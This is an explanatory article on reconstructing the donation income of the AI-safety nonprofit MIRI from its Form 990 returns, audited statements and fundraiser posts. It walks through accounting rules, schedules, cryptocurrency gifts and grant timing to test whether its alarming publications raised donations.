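# Reconstructing AI safety nonprofits' income from Form 990 filings and financial reports

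## What is being reconstructed, and why does it matter?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the danger that AI systems smarter than people could pose to humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For most of its history it did technical research, but since 2023 it has mainly tried to persuade governments and the public to stop the development of such systems. It depends on donations. Like other US charities of its size, it must file a yearly tax return, Form 990, with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and make it public. It also publishes its accounts. Anyone can use these documents to work out how much it received each year.

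Reconstructing this income matters because some critics of AI safety groups say that alarming claims about AI bring in money, and that people should discount the claims accordingly. Legislators now hear both the warnings and the accusation. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, took part in a US Senate forum on AI in 2023. The tax returns can help show whether donors reward such claims.

### How MIRI changed

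Donors in different years were paying for different things. According to MIRI's strategy update of January 2024, the founders at first wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what researchers now call the alignment problem, which is how to make a very capable AI system pursue what its makers intend. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people interested in risks from AI. It also ran the Singularity Summit, a conference that Singularity University took over in December 2012. The institute agreed at the same time to drop "Singularity" from its name, and MIRI (2013) announced the new name on January 30, 2013. Older tax returns carry the older name, so searching by the institute's tax number, 58-2565917,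 is safer.

MIRI then focused on research, with theoretical work from 2013 and a more engineering-heavy programme from 2017. In December 2020 Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, wrote that the 2017 programme had "largely failed". MIRI cut back its research, spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, and in 2023 made policy and communications its top priorities. MIRI (2025) summarises this history as technical research until about 2022 and raising the alarm since then.

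MIRI published its two famously gloomy essays in 2022, before it made communications its main work and while it was not running a fundraiser. Its last formal fundraiser had been in 2019, according to its funding update from the end of 2024, and the next began in late 2025. People give more when asked, which will complicate any comparison between those years.

### Three explanations for the money

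The accusation is roughly that when an organisation warns that AI will probably kill everyone, it frightens people, who then donate to it. If MIRI is funded this way, its donations should rise after it publishes something alarming.

Public versions of the charge often differ slightly from the one to test here, which is that gifts rose after a publication. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported the claim by David Sacks, then President Trump's AI czar, that a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" is behind public hostility to AI. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reported allegations from Sacks and from OpenAI's Jason Kwon that certain safety advocates serve themselves or hidden billionaires. In the "Industrial Complex" story, the money comes first and pays for the alarm. A yearly income series can show whether gifts rose after a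 publication, but it is little help in testing that story because it cannot show what a donor hoped to buy.

Cryptocurrency prices are a rival explanation for the changes in MIRI's income. Early investors in currencies such as Ethereum became very rich in a few short booms, and some of them care about AI risk. If they give more when prices are high, MIRI's income will rise and fall with crypto prices regardless of what MIRI publishes.

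The series may also have no general cause and mainly reflect when a handful of people decided to give. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024, so one gift of several million dollars can make a year look like a surge of public support, and the next year, without such a gift, look like a collapse.

These explanations overlap, as MIRI's list of major donors shows. Its *Transparency and Financials* page lists twelve contributors who have each given at least $500,000. Five of them have cryptocurrency ties: Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum; Jed McCaleb, the developer of Ripple and Stellar; and three anonymous Ethereum investors, one of whom gave in 2017, one in 2018 and 2021, and one in 2026. An Ethereum investor who reads a frightening essay during a price boom and sends $2 million fits all three explanations. To distinguish between them, it helps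 to know not only the yearly total but also how many people gave, in what form, and in which month. If alarm moves donors in general, small gifts should increase along with large ones, even when cryptocurrency prices are falling.

### The four publications

Four works by MIRI authors serve as the alarming events in this test:

- April 1, 2022: "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", an essay by Yudkowsky on the web forum LessWrong.
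- June 5, 2022: "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI ruin*, also published on LessWrong.
- March 29, 2023: Yudkowsky's op-ed in TIME, which calls for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large AI training runs.
- September 16, 2025: *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares.

The date given for the book is its American release date. MIRI's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" release day!* (2025) lists that date and the British release two days later.

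These four differ in how much alarm they express. The April essay appeared on April Fools' Day, and its title is a joke, since MIRI had adopted no such strategy, but the body is mostly serious. In it, Yudkowsky argues that humanity is not going to solve alignment but that people should still work to improve the odds a little. The June essay, *AGI Ruin*, is a numbered list of reasons why artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, would kill everyone. Yudkowsky wrote it for people who already knew the field's vocabulary and tells everyone else to find a different introduction. In July, MIRI (2022) listed it among the institute's three major new posts.

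The 2023 op-ed and the 2025 book reached far more people than the 2022 essays. According to MIRI, the op-ed was the most visited page on TIME's website for a week. The book reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list. If alarm raises money by attracting new donors, the effect should be clearer in 2023 and 2025 than in 2022. The 2022 essays are also a fair test if alarm works by prompting people who already follow MIRI to give.

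It is also not obvious that despair helps fundraising, since someone who believes that nothing will work has a reason not to donate. In the April essay, Yudkowsky considers gaining resources by lying about how much hope there is, and rejects the idea. His own word is weak evidence of his honesty, but the lie he thought would bring in resources was an optimistic one, the opposite of what the critics have in mind.

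### The accounting terms

An invented charity can illustrate the vocabulary. Its fiscal year, the twelve months that one set of accounts covers, runs from January to December. It starts the year with $500,000 in the bank and no debts. During the year, donors send it $300,000, the bank pays it $40,000 in interest, it sells $10,000 of books, and it spends $350,000. On December 10, a foundation promises it another $200,000 without conditions, to arrive the following March.

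Contributions are gifts and grants. Here they total $500,000, which includes the $300,000 that arrived and the $200,000 that was promised. The promise counts because the charity uses accrual accounting, so it records income when it earns it or when someone promises it unconditionally, even if the cash comes later.

Total revenue is the sum of contributions, interest and book sales, which is $550,000. Net assets are everything the charity owns, including what others owe it, minus its debts. They rise from $500,000 to $700,000 (500,000 + 550,000 − 350,000). The bank balance at the end of December is $500,000, the same as at the start.

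If the charity then publishes a frightening essay in February, someone relying on bank statements will see $200,000 arrive in March and credit the essay, although the foundation had promised the money before Christmas. The accounts avoid this error by recording the gift in the earlier year, but this depends on when the fiscal year ends. If it had ended on November 30, the promise and the essay would have fallen in the same fiscal year, and someone relying on the accounts could make the same mistake.

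Contributions are the right figure for a question about donors, because total revenue and net assets also change with investment returns. This matters for MIRI, which keeps most of its reserves in stocks and bonds. At the end of 2024, it gave a good year in the markets as one of two reasons it still had over two years of spending in reserve.

### Where the figures come from

The series relies mainly on Form 990, which separates contributions from other revenue in a standard layout, so readers can compare MIRI's figure with another charity's. The public copy omits donors' names, and yearly totals don't show when in the year a gift arrived. An organisation whose fiscal year follows the calendar must file by mid-May, but the IRS grants an automatic extension to mid-November. A year's figure may therefore become available almost a year after that year ends, and online copies can take longer.

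Audited statements are yearly accounts that follow US accounting rules and that an independent accountant has checked. They show restrictions on gifts, such as money that the charity may spend only in later years, but they seldom name donors. MIRI has posted an accountant's report for every year from 2012 to 2025, but the reports for 2012 to 2015 are reviews, which offer less assurance than audits. In a review, the accountant questions the managers and looks for implausible figures but doesn't test the underlying records as an auditor would. The 2026 report is due in late 2027. This delay matters most for measuring the book's effect on donors, because the book came out with 106 days of 2025 left and much of any effect would fall in 2026.

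The organisation's own posts are the quickest source, and often the only one that ties a gift to a month or a reason, but fundraising posts don't follow accounting standards. For example, on its 2025 campaign page, MIRI reports that donors helped raise "just over $1.8M" and secured all the matching funds, which were a $1.6 million grant that MIRI would receive only to the extent that other donations matched it. The $1.8 million cannot include the grant, because donors had to give $1.6 million themselves to secure all of it. The campaign must therefore have raised about $3.4 million in total, but the page doesn't give that figure or show which fiscal year each part belongs to.

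Funders' grant lists can identify the sources of money that the tax return shows only as part of a total. A foundation that publishes its grants usually gives the recipient, amount, date and purpose, often within months of the decision. The most useful list for MIRI is from Open Philanthropy, the large grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. But each list covers only one funder, and most wealthy individuals don't publish one. A grant's date also may not show which year the income belongs to. In April 2020, for example, MIRI announced a $7.7 million grant from Open Philanthropy to cover two years, and the announcement alone doesn't show how much of it to count as 2020 income.

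### Donors' behaviour and authors' motives

If contributions did jump after each of the four publications, that would show that donors gave more after MIRI's authors published something alarming. It would not show that the authors wrote for the money, because a sincere warning that convinces its readers will also move some of them to give. Donations for flood relief also go up after honest reporting of a flood.

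If contributions instead stayed flat, that would count against the claim that alarm brings in money from MIRI's donors. It would not show that the authors were honest, since a person can write for money and misjudge the audience. The figures are equally consistent with an honest author and a mercenary one, whether or not contributions rose.

Evidence about motive has to come from other sources, and there is a little of it. MIRI reports that the book cost far more to produce and promote than it has earned, and its authors wrote before the release that they would never "see a dime" unless sales went far beyond their expectations. That counts against royalties as the motive. It has no bearing on whether they sought donations, since a loss-making book could still attract them, perhaps enough to cover the loss.

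## How is a year's income read from a Form 990, and why does the audit show a different total?

MIRI's documents for 2024 contain four figures that could be called its income. Its tax return, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, lists gross receipts of $2,311,264, total revenue of $1,534,913 and contributions of $595,907. Its audited accounts, *Financial Statements*, list total revenue of $2,065,433. None of these figures is a mistake, but treating gross receipts as donations would make donations look almost four times as large as they were.

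Gross receipts are so large because they include the full price of any investments MIRI sold, and most of that was money MIRI already had. The return's total revenue includes only the profit on those sales. But it also includes dividends and interest, which came to $619,340 in 2024, more than donors gave that year, so contributions are still the figure to find.

### From a name to a figure

These steps work for any US charity that files the full form:

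1. Find the employer identification number, the nine-digit tax number that the IRS gives each organisation. MIRI's is 58-2565917.
2. Download the return for the year from ProPublica, the IRS or the organisation's own website.
3. Turn to Part VIII, the statement of revenue, and take line 1h. This is the sum of lines 1a to 1f, which cover joint fundraising campaigns, membership dues, fundraising events, related organisations, government grants and all other gifts. The same figure appears on the first page, in Part I, line 8.
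4. Check that the parts add up to total revenue on line 12. For MIRI in 2024, contributions of $595,907, dividends and interest of $619,340, net gains on sales of $274,675 and other revenue of $44,991 make $1,534,913.
5. Look for an amended return. An organisation that finds an error can file the form again, and a tick in the "Amended return" box near the top of the first page marks the new version.
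6. Open the next year's return and compare its "Prior Year" column. MIRI's 2024 return has contributions of $1,200,992 for 2023, the same as its 2023 return. A mismatch would be a reason to look harder for an amendment.

The easiest place to start is Nonprofit Explorer, a free database from the news organisation ProPublica. Its page *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* has the main figures from MIRI's returns for 2010 to 2024, and documents going back to 2001. For years before 2010, readers have to get the figures from the documents. ProPublica warns that the page may not reflect an amended return, and that two download links for one year may mean the return was amended. MIRI also posts its returns, starting with 2000.

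The IRS's XML files, which are machine-readable copies of electronically filed returns, are useful for comparing dozens of charities because a given tag always holds the same line of the form. For example, the tag for contributions on the first page is CYContributionsGrantsAmt, where CY stands for "current year", and in MIRI's 2018 file it holds 5518515. ProPublica also offers its data through an interface that other software can query. If a return isn't available elsewhere, anyone can ask the charity to show it to them.

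Audits are harder to find because ProPublica carries them only for nonprofits that spent at least $750,000 of federal grant money in a year. MIRI's returns for 2021 and 2024 list no government grants, so the place to look for its audits is its own website.

Several other sites republish return data, including schedules that ProPublica's summary leaves out, but they are worth checking against the form. Siviq's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* has a chart of MIRI's history that skips from 2022 to 2024. For 2018, the same page lists both "Revenue per Audited Statements" ($5,708,399) and "Total Revenue per Audited Statements" ($4,919,510). Only the second is the audited total. The larger figure is the return's total, reached by adjusting the audited one.

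### Missing years and misplaced money

According to ProPublica, an organisation with revenue under $200,000 and assets under $500,000 can file a shorter form, the 990-EZ. One that makes less than $50,000 need only send the IRS an electronic postcard confirming that it still exists, and ProPublica's database omits these postcards. A gap at the start of a young charity's series therefore usually means a small income, so recording it as zero would be wrong. MIRI's revenue has been well above $200,000 since at least 2010, when it was $914,898, so it has not been eligible for the shorter form.

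A gap can also mean that another organization reported the money on its return. FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency* explains that this AI safety research group spent most of 2022 as a project of the Players Philanthropy Fund and incorporated as a separate nonprofit in October of that year. The fund was its fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives and manages money for a project without its own charitable status. A series built only from FAR.AI's returns would miss most of 2022, so some of the apparent growth in 2023 would come from the change in who filed.

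MIRI's series has the opposite problem, because it includes some money for other people's work. Intellispect, another site that republishes return data, lists a $221,000 grant to MIRI from the charity Founders Pledge for "AI Impacts", a research project that MIRI has hosted. At the end of 2023, MIRI still held $416,870 that donors had restricted to AI Impacts. It would be odd to count those gifts as a response to an essay by Yudkowsky. The return doesn't list them separately, but the audit's note on restricted funds gives a rough idea of their size.

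MIRI tends to use nearly all of the automatic extension to mid-November to file its Form 990. It signed its 2018 return on November 13, 2019, and its 2024 return on November 7, 2025. The audit is sometimes finished sooner. The accountants dated their 2024 report June 4, 2025, five months before MIRI signed the return for the same year. If the audit and the return agree on contributions, the audit can provide that figure earlier.

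### What the schedules add

Schedules are attachments to the main form, and an organisation uses a checklist in Part IV to determine which ones it must complete. Four of them contain information about where the money came from.

A charity uses Schedule A to show whether it has broad enough support to count as a public charity. It adds up five years of gifts, then adds investment income and similar receipts to get its total support. If a donor gave more than 2% of total support over the five years, the charity subtracts the excess from the gifts. The remaining gifts are its "public support", and the charity passes if they are at least a third of total support.

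Suppose a charity has total support of $10 million, so the cap is $200,000. A donor who gave $1.2 million over the five years is $1 million above the cap, while a hundred donors who gave $10,000 each add nothing to the total above it. That total therefore gives readers a rough idea of how much the charity depends on large donors, without identifying them.

For 2020 to 2024, MIRI's Schedule A has these figures:

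| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Gifts included | $16,327,484 |
| Total support | $18,068,990 |
| Cap per donor (2% of total support) | $361,380 |
| Part of gifts above the cap | $4,378,600 |
| Public support | $11,948,884 (66.13%) |

Large donors gave more than the amount above the cap, because each of them also gave the $361,380 below it. If there was only one such donor, they gave $4,739,980, or 29% of the gifts included, and if there were five, they gave about $6.2 million in total, or 38%.

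These percentages still greatly understate how far MIRI depends on large donors. Organisations must leave out of Schedule A any "unusual grants", roughly gifts so large and unexpected that they would distort the test. MIRI's Schedule A lists $5,307,865 for 2021, but Part VIII of its 2021 return lists contributions of $25,771,321. MIRI presumably treated the other $20,463,456 as unusual, so its Schedule A leaves out more money than it includes. If a handful of donors gave that money, which seems likely if it was classed as unusual, large donors supplied at least 68% of the $36.8 million in contributions on MIRI's returns for those five years.

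The cap also doesn't apply to gifts from government bodies or other publicly supported organisations. Many rich people give through a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity that passes the money on at their suggestion. The gift then normally counts as coming from that charity, so the cap doesn't affect it. Something like this probably happened at MIRI. If its $7.7 million grant from Open Philanthropy in 2020 had counted in full as one capped donor's gift, that grant alone would have put about $7.3 million above the cap, but the whole line is only $4.4 million. Unless the schedule was filled in wrongly, some of the grant must have reached MIRI through an organisation exempt from the cap or been excluded as unusual.

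The public support percentage can fall from one return to the next simply because interest rates went up, since investment income counts towards total support but never towards public support. MIRI's percentage fell from 74.27% on its 2023 return to 66.13% on its 2024 return, and investment income accounts for about 10 of the 34 percentage points between the 2024 figure and 100%. The fall therefore doesn't by itself show that MIRI depends more on a few people.

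Part VIII is a better source for the yearly figures than Schedule A. Schedule A's 2022 column is $5,052 lower than Part VIII of the 2022 return, with no explanation.

Schedule B lists a charity's large donors by name for the IRS, but the charity can withhold the names from the public. MIRI's posted return for 2024 omits the schedule. MIRI's *Top Contributors* fills some of the gap by listing people and organisations that have given at least $5,000 and agreed to be named. Of the 4,473 contributors in MIRI's history, a 2024 copy ranks Open Philanthropy first with $14,758,050, followed by Vitalik Buterin with $5,411,216 and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative with $1,101,000. These amounts are totals across all years and include matching funds unlocked by a donor's gift, so they can't be used as yearly figures.

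Another way to identify donors is to look for MIRI in the returns of grantmaking organisations, which list their recipients. Intellispect's profile of MIRI for 2021 identifies 11 grants worth $669,612, only 2.6% of that year's contributions. Several came through organisations such as Schwab Charitable, which manages donor-advised funds, so the original donors' names are still missing.

Schedule M covers noncash gifts, including cryptocurrency. A charity must complete it if it received more than $25,000 of them in the year. The schedule lists the kind of property, its value and the number of gifts. According to Siviq, MIRI's Schedule M for 2018 listed 135 gifts of miscellaneous securities worth $189,003 in total, an average of $1,400, and 4 gifts of publicly traded securities worth $19,940 in total.

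Those 135 gifts may well have been mostly cryptocurrency. MIRI's 2021 return lists $126,637 of assets as "other securities", and MIRI's *Independent Auditor's Report for 2023* (2024) lists the same amount as cryptocurrencies at the end of 2022. This suggests that MIRI used to report its cryptocurrency as securities, though it doesn't show what people gave in 2018.

In 2024 MIRI received $9,998 of noncash gifts, too little to require a Schedule M. The audit shows that these gifts were all in Tether, a cryptocurrency designed to stay at one dollar.

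The noncash figure covers only gifts that arrive in a form other than cash, so it can miss donations funded by cryptocurrency. If someone made a fortune in Ethereum, sold some and sent MIRI the dollars, the gift would not be counted. A high noncash figure is therefore decent evidence for the cryptocurrency explanation, but a low one is only weak evidence against it.

### Turning the audited total into the return's total

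Part XI of Schedule D reconciles the audited total revenue to the total revenue on the return. The two totals usually differ for mundane reasons, but working through a few years of reconciliations is worthwhile because it shows which differences involve donors.

The largest adjustment is for unrealised gains, which are increases in the value of investments that MIRI still owns. US accounting rules count these gains as income in the audited accounts, but Form 990 excludes them from revenue and lists them in a separate calculation of net assets.

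Donated office space also makes the two totals differ. In 2023 MIRI used offices in Berkeley free of charge. The audited accounts record the rent it would otherwise have paid, $224,584, as both income and an expense, so the donation doesn't change MIRI's net assets. The Form 990 leaves this amount out of revenue.

Finally, MIRI subtracts investment management fees from investment income before reaching total revenue in its more recent accounts. The fees are an expense on the return, so the calculation has to add them back.

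For 2023, then:

$2,974,646 − $910,574 (unrealised gains) − $224,584 (office space) + $23,556 (fees) = $1,863,044

This is exactly the total revenue on the 2023 return. The same method works for other years, with small discrepancies:

| | 2018 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audited total revenue | $4,919,510 | −$490,936 | $2,974,646 | $2,065,433 |
| Take out unrealised gains, or add back losses | +$788,889 | +$2,430,345 | −$910,574 | −$558,102 |
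| Take out donated office space | 0 | −$32,530 | −$224,584 | 0 |
| Add back investment fees | 0 | 0 | +$23,556 | +$27,580 |
| Result | $5,708,399 | $1,906,879 | $1,863,044 | $1,534,911 |
| Total revenue on the return | $5,708,399 | $1,906,891 | $1,863,044 | $1,534,913 |

The $2 difference in 2024 comes from rounding. The audit has unrealised gains of $558,102 and fees of $27,580, while the return has $558,101 and $27,581. The calculation is exact with the return's figures. The $12 difference in 2022 comes from the unrealised loss, which must have been $12 larger on the return for its net assets to add up.

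MIRI has published two figures for its total revenue in 2023. The original 2023 audit has $2,998,202, while the 2024 accounts, which repeat the 2023 figures for comparison, have $2,974,646. The $23,556 difference is the investment fees. The original audit listed those fees as an expense, as the return does, so they need to be added back only when starting from the lower figure.

In 2018 and 2022, MIRI's audited total was lower than the total on its Form 990 because its investments lost value. In 2022, donors gave MIRI $1.6 million, but its audited "total revenue, support, and gains" was negative by almost half a million dollars.

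The choice of figure would change the answer to this inquiry's main question. From 2022 to 2023, the year of the TIME op-ed, MIRI's contributions fell by 25%, from $1,598,557 to $1,200,992. Its audited total revenue rose by about $3.5 million over the same period, mostly because the stock market recovered. A critic who cited only the total could present the increase as the reward for alarming people.

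### Contributions agree in both documents

Contributions need no such calculation, but MIRI's audited accounts split them between two lines, "Grants and contracts" and "Contributions". In 2023 these were $922,000 and $278,992, which add up to the $1,200,992 on the return. The 2022 figures also match exactly. In 2024 the two lines were $422,338 and $173,568, which add up to $595,906, $1 less than on the return.

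The line called "Contributions" holds less than a quarter of what donors gave in 2023, so using it alone would badly understate their giving. The accounts also have a line for "contributed nonfinancial assets", which is the donated office space. A series built from the return should leave this out. The office space was a real gift and could arguably be counted as support, but the return excludes it from contributions, and mixing the two definitions would inflate the 2023 figure and make it not comparable with other years.

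At another charity, the audit's "Grants and contracts" line might include payments for services, which the return would report as program service revenue. It is best to check that the audit and the return agree for a year or two before relying on the audit alone.

MIRI passes this check for three consecutive years, so its audit can supply a figure for 2025. MIRI's *Financial Statements* for 2025, with an auditors' report dated July 15, 2026, list $1,471,502 in contributions and $818,454 in grants and contracts, for a total of $2,289,956. They list book sales and royalties of $377,593 separately, so the total for gifts doesn't include them.

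Agreement between the two documents shows that MIRI and its accountants used the same rule for deciding what income to count and when. That rule doesn't suit every purpose, because both documents can record a multi-year gift or a conditional grant in a year the reader wouldn't expect.

### Cryptocurrency gifts

MIRI records a gift of cryptocurrency as a contribution equal to the coins' value on the day they arrive. Later price changes are MIRI's gain or loss and don't change contributions.

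If a donor sends MIRI coins worth $1 million on a Monday and MIRI sells them on Friday for $950,000, the return will show $1 million in contributions and a $50,000 loss on the line for sales of assets, so total revenue will be $950,000. Counting the contribution as $1 million seems right, since the donor did give up something worth that much.

MIRI's 2021 return has this pattern on a much larger scale. Intellispect lists $20,584,938 of noncash gifts, or 80% of that year's contributions, and a net loss of $495,133 on sales of assets. Because of that loss, the return correctly reports total revenue ($25,558,423) that is lower than contributions ($25,771,321). The return's summary figures don't identify which assets MIRI sold at a loss. Donated cryptocurrency is the most likely candidate, since MIRI had only $126,637 of it left at the end of the year. The loss was about 2.4% of the value of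 the noncash gifts, and cryptocurrency prices can change by that much within hours.

The same thing happened on a small scale in 2014, when a loss of $129,329 on sales pushed MIRI's total revenue below its contributions. In 2013, gains of $365,806 on sales made up about a fifth of total revenue, so a series based on total revenue would count those market gains as donations.

In 2025, the accounting rule changed for coins that MIRI keeps. Until then, MIRI recorded a donated coin at its value on arrival. It had to write that value down if the price fell seriously, but it couldn't record a rise until it sold the coin.

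This understated the value of MIRI's holdings. MIRI held Stellar lumens, the currency of a payment network that Jed McCaleb helped to create, and its accounts valued them at $126,085 at the end of 2024. On January 1, 2025, MIRI adopted ASU 2023-08, a new US accounting standard that requires organisations to value such coins at their current market price. The change added $201,261 to MIRI's net assets, because the lumens had been worth about $327,000.

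MIRI added that $201,261 directly to its opening net assets for 2025, as an adjustment for earlier years. It wasn't donated in 2025 and isn't in that year's revenue, so anyone estimating donations from the change in net assets between balance sheets would need to subtract it.

From 2025 on, audited revenue includes changes in the price of cryptocurrency. The price of lumens fell during the year, and MIRI's accounts include a loss of $131,810 on cryptocurrency, nearly all of it on coins that it still held in December. A reconciliation for 2025 will need an extra line to remove the unrealised part of this loss.

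The new standard does not change the contributions series, because MIRI still records a gift of cryptocurrency at its value when received. In 2025 it received $118,510 of cryptocurrency, about 5% of the year's contributions. Its remaining 979,542 lumens were worth $196,383 at year-end, so price swings will have little effect on its audited revenue unless it receives much more cryptocurrency and keeps it.

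## In which year does a gift count, and how do fundraiser posts fit the books?

MIRI says its December 2025 fundraiser raised $3.4 million, but its audited accounts for all of 2025 list only $2.3 million in gifts and grants. Most discrepancies like this result from timing. They matter here because a gift recorded in the wrong year can make donors appear to have responded to a book that didn't exist when they decided to give.

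### The rules for promises, restrictions and conditions

The year in which a gift counts depends mainly on whether the charity still has to do something to earn it. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes the accounting rules that US nonprofits follow, covers gifts in Subtopic 958-605 of its rulebook. It clarified those rules in 2018 with ASU 2018-08.

An unconditional promise, like the foundation's $200,000 in the earlier example, counts in the year it is made, even if the donor will pay over several years. The nonprofit records a promise of later payments at slightly less than its face amount, since money due in three years is worth less than money today. A funder's non-binding plan to give doesn't count as a promise.

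A time restriction delays when a nonprofit can spend a gift, but not when the gift counts as income. MIRI's accounts have one column for money with donor restrictions and another for money without. A time-restricted gift goes into the restricted column when it arrives. As each year's share becomes available, MIRI moves it to the other column on a line called "Net assets released from restrictions". The move subtracts from one column what it adds to the other, so total income stays the same.

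A charity doesn't record a conditional gift as income until it meets the condition. Under the 2018 update, a gift is conditional if the charity must overcome some barrier to get it and the donor can keep the money, or take it back, if the charity fails. Matching grants usually work this way. If the cash arrives before the charity meets the condition, the charity records it as a debt.

Suppose that three donors each offer a charity $300,000 in December 2025:

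| Offer | Income | Money the charity can spend |
|---|---|---|
| A promise to pay $100,000 a year from 2026 to 2028 | Just under $300,000 in 2025 | $100,000 a year from 2026 to 2028 |
| $300,000 now, to spend at $100,000 a year from 2026 to 2028 | $300,000 in 2025 | $100,000 a year from 2026 to 2028 |
| $300,000 if the charity raises as much from others, which it does in March 2026 | $300,000 in 2026 | $300,000 in 2026 |

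One 2026 grant mixes the two kinds of promise. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million for the new alignment research organisation, plus $52 million that depends on its hiring success and computing needs. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* mentions only the $160 million total, the funder's largest AI safety grant. If the base has no conditions of its own, US rules would count all $108 million as income in the year of the promise, however slowly the money arrives. The other $52 million would count only as Resolution met the conditions. Using the headline figure for that year's income could overstate it by 48%.

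### The 2021 gift that MIRI could not fully spend until 2025

In 2021 an anonymous cryptocurrency investor gave MIRI 3,001 MKR, the voting token of the Ethereum project MakerDAO. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* reports that MIRI sold the tokens for $15,592,829. The donor allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5 million a year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5,592,829 starting in 2025.

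The donor attached a time restriction but no condition, so the whole gift counted as income in 2021. If MIRI followed the schedule, it should have had $5,592,829 of time-restricted money left at the end of 2024. But its accounts for that year list $6,085,297, which is $492,468 more.

The extra money reflects a fall in the token's price. According to MIRI's 2023 audit, the time-restricted balance fell from $11,085,297 at the end of 2022 to $8,585,297 at the end of 2023, a drop of exactly $2.5 million. Adding back the same amount for both 2022 and 2021 gives a starting value of $16,085,297, or about $5,360 per token. This was presumably the value MIRI recorded when it received the tokens. MIRI then sold them for about $5,196 each, 3% less.

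If this explanation is right, the loss on the sale was $492,468. ProPublica lists a net loss of $495,133 on all of MIRI's asset sales in 2021, and the $2,665 difference could easily come from other sales.

Schedule A of MIRI's 2024 return provides an even better check. It leaves out $20,463,456 of the contributions for 2021, apparently as unusual grants. The post about the MKR gift also announced a gift from Vitalik Buterin of 1,050 ether (Ethereum's currency), worth $4,378,159. Subtracting that gift from the omitted amount leaves $16,085,297, which matches the starting value to the dollar, so a coincidence seems very unlikely.

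MIRI lost the $492,468 when it sold the tokens, but the amount stayed in the restricted balance, presumably because MIRI charged the loss to its unrestricted funds. In 2025 the time-restricted balance fell from $6,085,297 to zero.

These figures make it possible to build two series. The booked series has contributions in the year in which the accounts record them. The spendable series takes the $16,085,297 out of 2021 and adds back what the donor allowed MIRI to spend each year:

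| Year | Booked | Spendable part of the MKR gift | Spendable total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $25,771,321 | $2,500,000 | $12,186,024 |
| 2022 | $1,598,557 | $2,500,000 | $4,098,557 |
| 2023 | $1,200,992 | $2,500,000 | $3,700,992 |
| 2024 | $595,907 | $2,500,000 | $3,095,907 |
| 2025 | $2,289,956 | $5,592,829 | $7,882,785 |

Over the five years, the spendable series totals $492,468 less than the booked one because the money lost in the sale was never available to spend. Subtracting only the sale price from 2021 would leave that loss in the year's figure, making it $12.7 million instead of $12.2 million.

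The table moves only the MKR gift. MIRI also holds gifts that donors restricted to a purpose, such as the AI Impacts project, but those balances were under $500,000 at the end of every year from 2021 to 2025.

The spendable series rises by $4.8 million in 2025, the year Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of that rise, $3.1 million (65%) comes from the schedule that the MKR donor set in 2021, so it would have arrived without the book. The other $1.7 million comes from new gifts, which could be a response to the book.

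A reader can make this mistake even without building a multi-year series. MIRI's 2025 accounts show total revenue without donor restrictions of $10,638,410, up from $4,821,308 a year earlier. Revenue appears to have more than doubled in the year of the book, but the 2025 figure includes $6,410,651 released from restrictions, and all but about $325,000 of that is the MKR gift.

The booked series better shows what donors did, because it puts the MKR gift in the year the donor gave it. However, it falls by 94% between 2021 and 2022, and a reader could mistake that drop for donors' reaction to the gloomy essays of 2022. The spendable series better shows what MIRI could afford. In 2024, donors gave less than $600,000 in new money, but MIRI could also draw on $2.5 million from 2021.

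### Open Philanthropy's grant of 2020

MIRI (2020) announced a two-year grant of $7,703,750 from Open Philanthropy. If the grant was an unconditional promise, MIRI should have recorded all of it as income in 2020. But its contributions from all donors that year were $7,629,217, less than the grant alone.

The discount for later payment doesn't explain the 1% gap, because MIRI had other money coming in. The announcement also lists $300,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) and $100,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, a fund within the effective altruism movement. Open Philanthropy was also paying MIRI about $1.06 million in 2020 as the second half of a 2019 grant. With the new grant, these come to about $9.2 million before any ordinary donations, so MIRI must have booked part of the new grant in another year.

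The grant was most likely split evenly between 2020 and 2021. According to Intellispect's copy of the return, about $5.19 million of MIRI's 2021 contributions came in cash. Half of the grant, $3,851,875, fits within that total and leaves $1.33 million from other cash donors, which is close to what MIRI received in total in 2022. The return also lists no pledges or grants receivable at the end of 2021, so by then MIRI had received all of the grant that it had booked.

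Open Philanthropy's page describes the grant as general support and mentions neither a condition nor a payment schedule. But the page uses the word "recommended", which may matter because Open Philanthropy advised on grants that other bodies paid. If those bodies had committed only to the first year, the second year's money was only planned, and MIRI was right under the rules to wait. The grant agreement could also have included a condition that neither organisation mentioned in public.

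A different split is possible because more than one funder paid. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020) lists what is clearly the same grant at $6,243,750, awarded in February 2020. Good Ventures is the foundation that funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants. Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, was originally going to provide the remaining $1,460,000. Open Philanthropy later ended its partnership with Delo, and MIRI updated its post to note that other funders had supplied the money.

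An even split seems more likely than MIRI booking the Good Ventures part in 2020 and the rest in 2021. That booking would leave $1,385,467 of 2020 income for everything else. This isn't enough to cover the BERI grant, the Long-Term Future Fund grant and the second half of the 2019 grant, so it is possible only if MIRI had already booked that second half in 2019. Even then, all its other donors together would have given less than $1 million in 2020.

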